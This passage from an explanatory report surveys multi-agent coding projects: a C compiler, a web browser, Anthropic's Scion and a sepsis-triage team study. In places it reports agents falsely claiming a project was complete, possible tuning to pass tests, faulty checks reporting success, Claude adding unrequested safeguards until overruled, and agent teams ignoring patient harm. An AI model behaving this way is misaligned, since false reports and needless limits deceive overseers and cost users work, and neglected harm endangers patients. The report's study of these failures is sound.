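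The simple arithmetic in the first section predicts much of this, since $0.95^{20}$ is 36%, close to the 39% of series in which no step went wrong. The rest recovered by the end. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code.

When the researchers told the agent each time a request failed verification and allowed one repair, the share of completed series rose from 51% to 59%. The message didn't name the fault or describe the project's history, so the gain came from verification and the extra repair, not from a better project record. Agents repaired more of their mistakes when they were told which test had failed.

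### Harness-of-Harness and its shooter game

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an ordinary coding agent in repeated rounds. In each round, the same model plays three roles, each with its own instructions and permissions.

In each round, the planner reads the requirements and the previous round's test report, then writes a development document with up to three priorities and a list of working features that the next change must not break. The developer carries out this plan and is the only role that may change the software. The tester then receives a frozen copy of the software, which it operates as a user would and also inspects internally. It may mark a requirement as verified only if it can cite evidence, such as a screenshot or a recorded run, and it reports everything else as a gap. Rajasekaran's planner, by contrast, wrote its specification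 only once, at the start.

The researchers tested the system on 45 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, which asks agents to build playable games and scores them from 0 to 100. They used Codex with GPT-5.5. For comparison, they also told plain Codex to keep working for a second and a third pass:

| Passes | Plain Codex: score | Tokens | Harness-of-Harness: score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 2.6 million | 59.7 | 2.9 million |
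| 2 | 55.0 | 4.6 million | 64.8 | 5.7 million |
| 3 | 58.2 | 6.3 million | 71.5 | 8.4 million |

The total gain from one plain pass to three rounds of the system is 21.9 points. Two more plain passes add 8.7 points, so letting the agent work longer is enough to get about 40% of the gain. Another 10.1 points appear after the system's first round, when no earlier test report exists. They must come from the plan and the role instructions, so they are a benefit of clearer requirements. That leaves about 3 points for what the system carries from round to round, beyond what extra passes add.

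This split is rough, because three rounds of the system also used a third more tokens than three plain passes. The extra tokens don't explain the whole difference, though, since two rounds beat three plain passes with fewer tokens. The record's estimated share was larger in a direct test, where the final score fell by 6.3 points when the planner had to work without the earlier test evidence. On either estimate, the record contributed less than the plan or the extra work did.

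The run for the shooter game, *Fusepoint*, was much longer, lasting several days with Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. People stepped in only to restore network or model access. The developers describe the input as high-level requirements, but the requirements document specified a five-minute bomb-defusal mission, two control points that the player must capture in order, a defusal in three stages, 18 enemies in groups of 3, 5 and 10, and separate endings for success and failure. It left the engineering and the order of work to the agents. They also had tools for operating a game engine and for finding or generating images and 3D objects.

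The system committed its work to GitHub after each role's turn, together with a list of issues and the tester's evidence. The agents could therefore return to an earlier version, and a planner could see whether a feature had ever worked. This mattered because later changes kept breaking earlier ones. By round 70 the tester had recorded 81 issues and the system had closed 65, but it had reopened 17 after later changes brought the failures back.

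Yan, Su and colleagues judge the game complete and playable, with a coherent story and working combat. They base their account of its progress on the issue list, the commits and evidence the tester gathered by using live keyboard input and checking the sound and 3D objects. These records show that the agents kept finding and repairing faults for 70 rounds. They are weaker evidence of the game's quality, because the list of 81 faults leaves out any the tester missed, and 16 of the 81 were still open.

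### What the user has to supply

A small task from Raghavendra and colleagues shows a mistake that neither a project record nor more computation is likely to correct. The task is to write a function in a web browser that converts a written duration to milliseconds. A number without a unit means seconds, so "60" should give 60,000.

Suppose the user leaves that rule out and asks only for a function that "turns durations such as 60 or 1m1s into milliseconds". An agent could reasonably assume that a bare number is already in milliseconds. It writes the function and two tests:

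| Input | What the user wants | What the code returns | What the agent's test expects | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1m1s | 61,000 | 61,000 | 61,000 | Pass |
| 60 | 60,000 | 60 | 60 | Pass |

Both tests pass, and a timer that the user sets to 60 goes off after 0.06 seconds. A project record would preserve the wrong assumption for later sessions. Executable specifications written from the same sentence could enforce it, and further passes could add more tests based on it. A tester that tried the timer might suspect a mistake, but would still have to guess what the user meant. The user could easily prevent the error by adding one sentence to the request, if they knew it was needed.

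Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who provides such knowledge in practice, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task, which is different from knowing how to program. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they state exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts and notice the case it gets wrong.

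Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Sessions with novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Training in coding made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

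This is a correlation, unlike the experimental results above. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, estimated value, month and subject. But a model inferred both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, and users may look more expert when a session goes smoothly. A session counts as a verified success if the user is judged to have got what they wanted and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. This measure doesn't cover what happens once the software is in use, so if the user with the timer accepted the work without trying it, that session could still count as a verified success.

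## A C compiler written by sixteen agents

The duration function failed because only the user knew what a bare "60" meant. A C compiler translates C source code into instructions that a processor runs, and nearly all the rules it must follow are public. An official standard defines what each construct in the language must do, and programmers have built large test suites for C compilers over several decades. If the standard and the tests don't settle a question, a developer can compile the same program with GCC, a free compiler, and compare the results.

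Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, adds that compilers have clear layers, consistent naming and objective feedback. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026), about a compiler that an agent wrote along with machine-checked proofs, calls compiler correctness "in many ways an ideal context" for such work. But a single wrong rule in a compiler can silently break every program that depends on it.

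In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which its researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in the programming language Rust. The compiler is known as CCC, for "Claude's C Compiler".

### Sixteen loops and a folder of claims

Carlini asked the agents to write an optimizing compiler from scratch. It had to be able to replace GCC, compile the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and produce code for several kinds of processor. He specified parts of the design but not how to implement them. The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library.

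Each agent ran in a loop like Huntley's. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work and keep going until the compiler was perfect. The loop had no stopping condition, but one agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed every shell in its environment.

Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with a private copy of the code. A shared git repository connected them, and agents claimed tasks through it:

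1. The agent writes a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`, commits it and sends it to the shared repository.
2. If another agent has already sent a file with that name, git refuses the newcomer's commit because its copy of the project is out of date. The agent fetches the latest version, finds the conflict and picks another task.
3. The agent does the work, merges in what the others have changed, sends the result and deletes its claim.
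4. The loop starts a new session in a fresh container.

*Parallel subagents*, a set of UT Austin course slides, condenses the scheme into a dozen lines of git commands. The scheme stops two agents from claiming the same task, as Yegge's Beads does, but it doesn't record which tasks depend on others. Merge conflicts were frequent, and the agents resolved them on their own.

The agents had no leader, unlike those in some other projects, which were organized into planners and workers. Each agent usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem, but he gave some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, because models often rewrite functions that already exist, as Huntley had also found. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the speed of the programs it produced, the documentation, and the overall design as an experienced Rust programmer would judge it.

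### Tests for a reader with no memory

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", or the agent will solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw agents making new kinds of mistakes.

Every session began with a fresh agent, so he told the agents to keep detailed notes on the project's current state. To save room in the context window, his tests printed a few lines at most and sent the rest to log files. Each error went on one line with the word ERROR and the reason, so a text search would find both. The tests also calculated summary figures so the agents didn't have to count failures.

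Claude can't tell how much time has passed, and left alone it would spend hours running tests. Carlini added a `--fast` option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample stayed the same for each agent but differed between agents. With a fixed sample, a test that passed before a change and fails after it must reveal a fault. If the agent drew new tests each time, a drop in the pass rate from 97% to 96% might only mean that the new tests were harder. Giving agents different samples also means that together they cover more of the suite. If the samples are independent, sixteen samples of 10% include about 81% of all tests ($1 - 0.9^{16}$). Sixteen samples of 1% include only 15%, so agents still need to run the full suite at some point.

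Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones frequently. Carlini responded by adding continuous integration and enforcing it strictly.

### One bug that stopped all sixteen

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, so claim files couldn't help the agents divide the work. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it in its own way and overwrote the others' fixes.

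The UT Austin slides give a general condition for running two tasks in parallel. If task $A$ reads the files $R_A$ and writes the files $W_A$, and likewise for $B$, then neither may write anything that the other reads or writes:

$$W_A \cap (R_B \cup W_B) = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad W_B \cap (R_A \cup W_A) = \varnothing$$

Sixteen agents repairing the same few lines of a compiler clearly violate this.

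Carlini's solution relied on the fact that a C compiler translates each source file separately into assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. An assembler turns the assembly into binary code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. Compilers for the same system follow shared conventions, so pieces from different compilers can work together. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the kernel failed, the cause had to involve the files CCC had compiled.

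Imagine a kernel of eight files, A to H, in which CCC mistranslates C and F. If CCC compiles everything, the kernel always crashes at C and nobody gets as far as F. Now two agents receive different halves:

| Agent | Compiled with CCC | Compiled with GCC | Kernel starts? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H | No | Fault among A to D |
| 1 | A, B | all others | Yes | Fault in C or D |
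| 1 | C | all others | No | C is mistranslated |
| 2 | E, F, G, H | A, B, C, D | No | Fault among E to H |
| 2 | E, F | all others | No | Fault in E or F |
| 2 | E | all others | Yes | F is mistranslated |

The agents now have separate bugs to fix. They make the fixes in the compiler, since nothing is wrong with files C and F themselves. Halving also works for large builds. *CCC vs GCC* (2026), a user's comparison of the two compilers, counts 2,844 C files in an ordinary build of Linux 6.9, and about 12 tests are enough to find one file among them that exposes a bug. Two agents may still end up working on the same bug if it affects many files, but the agents no longer all start on the same one.

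This search assumes that one file is enough to cause the failure. After the search, Carlini still found pairs of files that failed together although each worked when GCC compiled the other. He doesn't give a cause, but one possibility is that a function in B calls a function in G, and CCC's version of each uses more temporary memory than GCC's. The kernel would have room for one oversized function but not for two. Testing A to D and then E to H would show no fault, because each half contains only one of the pair, so the search couldn't narrow any further.

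Delta debugging, the method he used for these cases, can also shrink a failing set by removing small groups of files. Starting with all eight files, the agent switches C and D back to GCC, and the kernel still fails, so they aren't needed for the failure. The same happens with E and F, then with A, then with H. That leaves B and G, and the kernel starts if either one is switched back. Trying every pair of files in the real kernel would have taken about four million tests.

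Other reference programs don't always let agents divide the work this neatly. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used parallel agents to move a C compiler and its machine-checked proofs to another proof language in six weeks. A mistake in one shared definition could spread into many agents' work, so the researchers had the shared definitions reviewed before most of the parallel work began.

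### What $20,000 bought

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The averages follow from Carlini's totals:

| | Total | Per session | Per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | just under $20,000 | $10 | 20 cents |
| Input tokens | 2 billion | 1 million | 20,000 |
| Output tokens | 140 million | 70,000 | 1,400 |

A line of code is usually about a dozen tokens, so the final program was only about 1% of what the agents wrote. The rest was reasoning, commands, notes, and code that they later replaced. The price leaves out Carlini's time, and he had used the same project to test earlier Claude models. He doesn't report a run with one agent, so nobody can tell how much faster sixteen were.

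CCC could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled large programs such as the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite, and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a functional compiler.

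Carlini lists serious limitations too. Even with every optimization turned on, CCC's output was less efficient than GCC's with all of them off. The assembler and linker were still unreliable, so he used GCC's for his demonstration. CCC also called GCC to compile the part of Linux that runs in the old 16-bit mode in which x86 computers start up. Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for that code, and CCC's version took more than 60. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities.

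The code's public page, Anthropic's *CCC*, describes a later version that uses its built-in assembler and linker by default. It lists PostgreSQL among the programs that pass all their tests without outside tools. But Claude wrote that list, and the page's only human-written paragraph warns that the documentation may be false and advises against using the compiler.

Carlini did more than "no human intervention" suggests. He never debugged the code with an agent, but he added continuous integration when the agents started breaking one another's work, and he devised the comparison with GCC when they got stuck on the kernel. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* made the same point. The agents could program without him, but they needed him to notice that the tests had stopped helping and to redesign those tests.

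### Faults that the tests had missed

Within hours of the release, a user reported that CCC couldn't compile "Hello world", the program beginners write first. Compilation worked on some systems and failed on others. CCC used some standard files from whatever copy of GCC was installed. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) traced the failure to CCC's fixed list of places to look for those files, which covered only GCC versions 10 to 14. Newer Linux systems came with version 15, so a test on one of them would have caught the problem.

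CCC also accepts many invalid programs. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by a veteran compiler writer, found that it allowed arithmetic on whole records and two variables with the same name in the same scope. The author attributes this to the training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The choice of tests is at least as likely an explanation. Building Linux or PostgreSQL checks that a compiler handles valid code, so a compiler that never rejected a program could still pass. The test suite could have included freely available tests for invalid C programs.

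Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, thought several of CCC's design choices showed a tendency to satisfy the tests instead of solving the general problem. He expected CCC to do poorly on code beyond its test suite. Regehr (2026) put that prediction to a much harder test. His research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to expose compilers that silently produce wrong results. An earlier user had found that CCC, despite its 99% pass rate, mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

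Regehr ran YARPGen until CCC failed, shrank the failing program to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix the compiler, with no guidance beyond that example and two reference compilers. Many of the bugs involved confusing signed numbers, which can be negative, with unsigned ones. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from Csmith produced no wrong results. That makes the true rate of wrong results for programs from either generator very likely below 1 in 65,000.

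So Lattner was right that the tests had missed basic errors, but those errors weren't built into the compiler's design. Eleven small repairs would not have been enough if the agents had shaped the whole compiler around their test suite, as Regehr had thought quite possible. He still doesn't consider CCC even a useful prototype by the standards of people who work on production compilers, because it barely optimizes and had the kind of bugs that serious compilers no longer have.

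Measurements of speed vary widely with the program:

- On eight programs from the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark, Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* measured an average loss of more than 70% compared with GCC. One of the eight crashed every time on an ARM processor.
- On a small simulator, Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, found CCC's version 2.76 times slower than optimized GCC but 12% faster than unoptimized GCC, so Carlini's own verdict doesn't hold for every program.
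- In *CCC vs GCC*, a series of 42 database operations took 10.3 seconds when unoptimized GCC had compiled SQLite, and 2 hours and 6 minutes when CCC had.

A single query took up 98% of the two hours, so the last result is less general than it looks. Without that query, CCC's version was roughly ten times slower than GCC's. The article attributes the query's slowness to roughly a billion repetitions of a step that was about four times slower, with a further two- to threefold slowdown because the larger program didn't fit in the processor's fast cache memory. But GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, far too quickly for a billion steps, so it must have taken a shortcut. CCC's version apparently missed the shortcut, perhaps because of a translation error that slowed the query without changing its answer, which a test that compares answers can't detect.

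The ordinary slowness comes from a simpler problem, CCC's poor use of registers. These are a processor's few very fast storage slots, and a good compiler keeps values in them as long as it can. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) shows what CCC does with a function that adds two numbers. Both numbers arrive in registers, but the compiled code copies them to memory and loads them back before adding them. When compiled with *lccc*, a later version that uses registers better, four of six small benchmarks took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long to run as with optimized GCC.

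### Compilers in the training data

Many critics replied that Claude had only reproduced what it had learned, since the code of GCC and other compilers is public. Lattner agrees that Claude drew on such code, and believes it in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang, into Rust. He sees nothing new in the design, but he calls it ridiculous to hold this against CCC, because he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

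His defence doesn't cover Carlini's description of the project as a "clean-room implementation". Carlini means that the agents had no internet access. In software law, the term usually means that the developers have never seen the original, and a model trained on GCC's code can't meet that standard. Lattner notes that observers found files in CCC that closely resemble existing ones. Shape of Code searched elsewhere for some of CCC's comments and found no matches, but such a search would miss code that a model had translated from another language.

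Copying matters less than familiarity to the question of how far agents can work alone. Prior knowledge surely helped, but it wasn't sufficient, because Opus 4.5 had presumably learned from the same public compilers and still couldn't write one that compiled a large project. An agent building a less familiar kind of software would have less to draw on. It would probably also have no finished program to compare its work with, as the agents had in GCC when they worked on the kernel, because most new software has no predecessor that already does the job. Comparing the two weeks with GCC's 37 years is misleading because, as Steve Sinofsky pointed out in a comment that InfoQ quotes, GCC fully handled the C of its day in 1987, and its developers spent the following decades keeping it up to date with new languages and machines.

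### Later compilers by single agents

Newer models have built smaller compilers without a team. Xiaomi had its MiMo-V2.5-Pro write a compiler for a small language resembling C, a university course project that usually takes students several weeks. The model's first complete version passed 137 of the course's 233 hidden tests, and it finished in 4.3 hours with a version that passed all of them.

A more ambitious project addressed the dependence on GCC. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had one Claude Sonnet 5 agent write a small operating system, which took 35 minutes, and then the compiler, assembler and linker to build it, which took another 6.2 hours of activity. These three tools total about 6,000 lines and handle only a reduced form of C for one type of processor, so they are much narrower in scope than CCC. But they include an assembler and a linker, which Carlini's agents had a lot of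 trouble with.

The agent still used GCC as the reference compiler while it rewrote the operating system in its reduced C, so any new failure had to come from the rewriting. To do without GCC, the agent then had the tools compile themselves. GCC compiled the tools' source code once, which produced stage 1. Stage 1 compiled the same source into stage 2, and stage 2 compiled it into stage 3. Stages 1 and 2 come from the same source, so if both work properly, they should produce the same output from the same input. Their outputs, stages 2 and 3, were identical byte for byte.

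A compiler can pass this test and still be wrong if it makes the same mistakes every time. So the agent also started the whole operating system, typed commands into it and compared the replies with the expected text. Monperrus counts 113 faults that the agent found and fixed. Of these, 91 were in the three tools and 45 had produced no error message.

One bug shows why an outside reference is valuable. The compiler miscalculated positions in a list, but it made the same mistake when storing a value and when reading it back, so the errors cancelled out and the agent's own test passed. The fault appeared only when a program read a list that Linux had written. Some of the agent's improvised checks were also faulty and printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed. The agent noticed only because an error message appeared directly above the word.

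## A web browser written by hundreds of agents

In January 2026, a few weeks before Carlini published the compiler, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, announced a web browser written by a much larger team of agents. Carlini's sixteen agents had no leader and chose their own tasks. Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, had first tried a team of equals too, but it made little progress, so the agents that wrote the browser had leaders.

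A browser suits such an experiment for some of the same reasons as a compiler. Public standards define how it should handle HTML (a page's content), CSS (its appearance) and JavaScript (the programs that run inside it), and anyone can see whether a page looks right. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview about the browser, Willison (2026) reports that the agents had copies of the standards in their repository. Early in the project, they also compared screenshots of their output with reference images.

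### Why the team of equals slowed down

Lin began with one agent, as he recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a follow-up to the announcement. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and then kept telling it to "keep going". It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the plan and often stopped to announce success. Newer OpenAI models followed instructions better, but a single agent would have taken far too long to build a complete browser. Lin wanted to know whether ten times the computation could produce ten times the useful work.

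Every agent in his first team had the same role. Agents claimed tasks by editing a shared file that showed who was doing what, and a lock allowed only one agent to edit it at a time. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and some edited the file without it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, according to Lin in the January announcement, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

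Simple arithmetic explains a slowdown of this size. Suppose that for each task an agent holds the lock for $h$ minutes and works without it for $w$ minutes. The team can't finish more than one task every $h$ minutes, so $N$ agents are faster than one agent by at most

$$\min\left(N,\ \frac{w+h}{h}\right)$$

If each agent holds the lock for 5 minutes and works without it for 10, the team can do at most the work of 3 agents, no matter how many it has.

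Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, but an edit failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This is close to how git settled competing claims in Carlini's project. The change reduced the waiting but revealed that agents avoided difficult tasks. No agent was responsible for a hard feature, so each made small, safe changes that were unlikely to conflict with another agent's.

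Carlini's agents, working as equals, did better, perhaps because of his tests. Once their code passed the easy tests, only hard ones were left to choose from. But he also used a newer model and gave some agents special roles, so the comparison doesn't show why they did better.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Lin's next team had separate roles. A planner set out the approach, and an executor, responsible for carrying it out, gave tasks to workers. When the executor finished, a judge decided whether the project needed another round. Workers could now concentrate on their own tasks, which solved most of the coordination problems.

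But each round took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan made at the start couldn't account for what the workers discovered. Lin therefore dropped the judge and let the executor plan and run continuously. The executor began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and claim that the project was complete. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs at once, including planning, research, review and merging.

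The final design splits the jobs up again, still without a judge. Here is one cycle, with tasks like those in a demonstration that Willison watched, where one machine was building the browser's CSS features:

1. The root planner reads the user's instructions and the current code and works out what is missing. It writes no code itself.
2. If the job is too large for one plan, it starts a subplanner for part of it, such as reading style sheets. The subplanner takes full responsibility for that part and can start subplanners of its own.
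3. The subplanner creates specific tasks, such as fixing how the browser handles CSS namespaces. It doesn't know which worker will take them.
4. A worker takes the task and completes it in its own copy of the repository. It doesn't communicate with other workers, and it resolves any merge conflicts itself.
5. The worker writes a handoff, which covers what it did, where it departed from the task, and any concerns or discoveries. The harness sends this to the planner that created the task.
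6. The planner fetches the latest code and decides what to do next. Even a planner that considered its part finished receives the handoff and can create more tasks.

When Willison saw it, this machine had been running for almost 46 hours, with nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. Nobody can redirect the agents during a run. Lin could only stop them, and he rewrote the instructions between runs.

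### What the agents built

The browser, FastRender, reached more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files after close to a week. At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once, around 300 on each machine. In his follow-up, Lin puts the highest rate at about 1,000 commits an hour, though he had told Willison "thousands". The average was much lower. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by the time of the interview, which is under 180 an hour even if they all came from that week.

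*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Lin's, describes compiling the browser and running it on Willison's own computer. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but its buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. Willison's own blog was legible, but a closing quotation mark was repeated where it should have appeared once. In the interview four days later, Lin showed him pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow to appear. The browser could display pages but not run the JavaScript programs in them, because an agent had switched JavaScript off while others were still building the part that runs it.

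Two of Cursor's other runs changed software that the company uses or sells. In one, agents moved the code of Cursor's editor from Solid to React, two libraries for building user interfaces. This took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed continuous integration and early checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. A person who read 500 changed lines an hour would need more than 900 hours to read them all.

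In the other run, a long-running agent rewrote a video-rendering feature in Rust and made it 25 times faster. Cursor had already merged the code and planned to release it soon. Of the three runs, this one is the best evidence that the agents' work was good enough to use, but its task was much narrower than building a browser.

### The dispute over "from scratch"

When Cursor announced the browser, its code was failing continuous integration on GitHub and came without build instructions. Critics doubted that it worked at all. The developers added instructions within days, and Willison built the browser successfully, which rebuts the strongest criticism, that it didn't work at all.

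The failing checks fit Lin's decision to let agents merge code with small errors and fix them soon afterwards. He says the number of errors stayed small and steady, but the code can still seldom build under those conditions. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits an hour, 1% of them break the build, and each break lasts six minutes. On average, one break is unrepaired at any time. If breaks occur independently, the chance that the code builds at a given moment is $e^{-1}$, about 37%. If 5% of commits break the build, the chance falls to $e^{-5}$, under 1%, although the errors still don't accumulate. Lin recommends that an agent regularly take a copy of the code and fix all the errors in it before release.

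Critics had a better case against the claim that the agents built the browser "from scratch". The agents used existing libraries to draw graphics (Skia), arrange the letters in text (HarfBuzz) and run JavaScript (QuickJS). They also copied and modified Taffy, a library that calculates the positions of elements for two of the main CSS layout methods. Layout is central to a browser, so Taffy did some of the work that the agents were supposed to do themselves.

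Lin replied that he had never told the agents which libraries they could use. One agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap while others were writing a JavaScript engine. For a later run, he listed forbidden libraries, and the agents complied. Willison points out that the display errors show the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine. Both points are fair, but "from scratch" still overstated what Cursor had published.

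The number of lines is poor evidence of how much the agents achieved. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how a programmer known as embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity for FastRender, spent three days directing a single Codex agent. This produced a 20,000-line browser that displayed HTML and CSS without any outside Rust libraries, though it used the operating system to draw text and images. FastRender had about 1.6 million lines by then, 80 times as many. Willison had expected such a project to need a sophisticated system of agents and millions of lines, but he changed his mind.

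The two projects don't show which method is better, because a skilled person guided the small one throughout and FastRender attempted many more features. A score on the public browser test suites would be more informative than either line count, as test scores were for the compiler, but Lin's posts don't include one.

### What limits a larger team

Even with 2,000 agents, most commits had no merge conflicts, because the planners gave workers tasks that overlapped little. When several agents did change the same file, Lin let them sort it out and accepted that some of their work would be wasted.

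Checking every change before merging it caused more trouble. Lin first used an integrator, an agent that reviewed and merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every commit to be free of errors was no better, since a single typo could stop the whole team. Many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and overwrite one another's repairs, as Carlini's agents had done with the Linux kernel. Allowing temporary errors avoided this because workers could leave errors outside their own tasks for others to fix.

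Disk speed also limited the agents, because hundreds of them were compiling a large program at the same time. In a later run, agents split the browser into many packages that could compile separately. The split badly broke the code at first, but the agents had it working again within a few days, and the team then worked several times faster.

A bad instruction also wastes more effort when more agents follow it. When Lin told the agents to implement the web standards, they spent time on features that few pages use. He attributes another problem to his specification: an early version had a structure that could never have supported a full browser. He also found that planners created only a few tasks when he asked for "many", and far more when he asked for 20 to 100.

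Lin reports that the amount of text the final system processes grows in proportion to the number of agents. This answers only part of his original question, because he doesn't measure the number of working features, which may grow more slowly.

### Why Anthropic replaced git

By the autumn of 2026, merging had become a bottleneck in everyday work at Anthropic. The company reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 in September (Anthropic, 2026). The September figure looks like a peak rather than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a company chart on which daily merges were about 17,000 in early September and peaked at 30,401 on 9 September. Even the early September number was several times the May figure.

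Git gives every user a complete copy of a project and its history, so people can work offline. Anthropic keeps its code in one repository, and a compressed copy of the current files, without the history, took up more than 25 gigabytes. Automatic testing fetched the code about 25 million times a day. Copying all the files each time would have meant more than 600 million gigabytes of traffic daily. According to *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026), the company at one point ran several hundred internal copies of the repository to spread the load.

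Seven engineers using Claude built a replacement, Scion, and moved the whole repository to it in five months. They also built a new code review tool, Antique, and several related systems. Scion keeps the project on central servers, since agents are always online and don't need a full copy. Its equivalent of a git commit lists only the files that changed, instead of pointing to a record of every file in the project. Fetching the code now takes seconds instead of minutes, and Scion needs 1/200 of the computing resources that the old internal copies used.

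Faster merging requires more than a faster store for the code. At 30,000 merges a day, one arrives every 2.9 seconds on average. If each change had to hold a lock on the main version while its tests ran, the tests would have to finish within that time. As Moore reports in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest* (2026), Anthropic gave up the single lock and relies heavily on tests that run after the merge and before the software goes into use. When changes made at the same time conflict, Claude usually fixes the problem before a person would have noticed. Lin had made much the same compromise for his browser, but Anthropic made it for its main codebase.

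Testing also came under strain. The number of automated test jobs at Anthropic rose 25-fold in six months, according to the company's *Agentic coding is straining CI*. Anthropic patched its test-selection service three times before it found a lasting solution.

The engineers had to guide the work on Scion. They often overruled Claude when reviews by other agents led it to add complicated safeguards against hypothetical problems. Scion also depends on existing cloud services to store its data. Newman compares it with a similar project at Google that took a larger team more than four years, though he acknowledges that Google's was harder.

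Scion's designers also had an existing system to follow. In *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke*, sunshowers (2026), a former Meta engineer, argues that Scion copies the design of Mononoke, Meta's version control server, whose code is public. The two systems record changes in the same way. The further accusation, that Anthropic's team copied Mononoke deliberately and hid it, rests on private information that outsiders can't check.

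Anthropic revised its post on 15 October to say more about earlier projects. typesanitizer, who works on version control at the software company Databricks, confirms in *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke* that the revision credits Mononoke for this method of recording changes. Some of the years Newman counts as saved therefore went into a design that Anthropic didn't have to invent. sunshowers still considers it "quite an achievement" to rebuild such a system in five months.

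### When nobody checks the whole

Lin's workers pay attention only to their own tasks, which makes a large team manageable but risks leaving nobody to check whether the finished parts work together safely. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine. The team's project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. All nine used the same Claude model, and in the basic version the programmers couldn't message one another.

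One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents couldn't meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

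They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. But more capable models don't always make worse teams. In a second job, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and was 12 to 17 points with the others.

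Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though a team of nine has more members who could run such a test, and the manager could have run one too.

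The researchers then tried several changes to the team. The table gives the results for the sepsis job, averaged over the models. The last column gives an estimate of how much of each gain came from more testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share of the gain from testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
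| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
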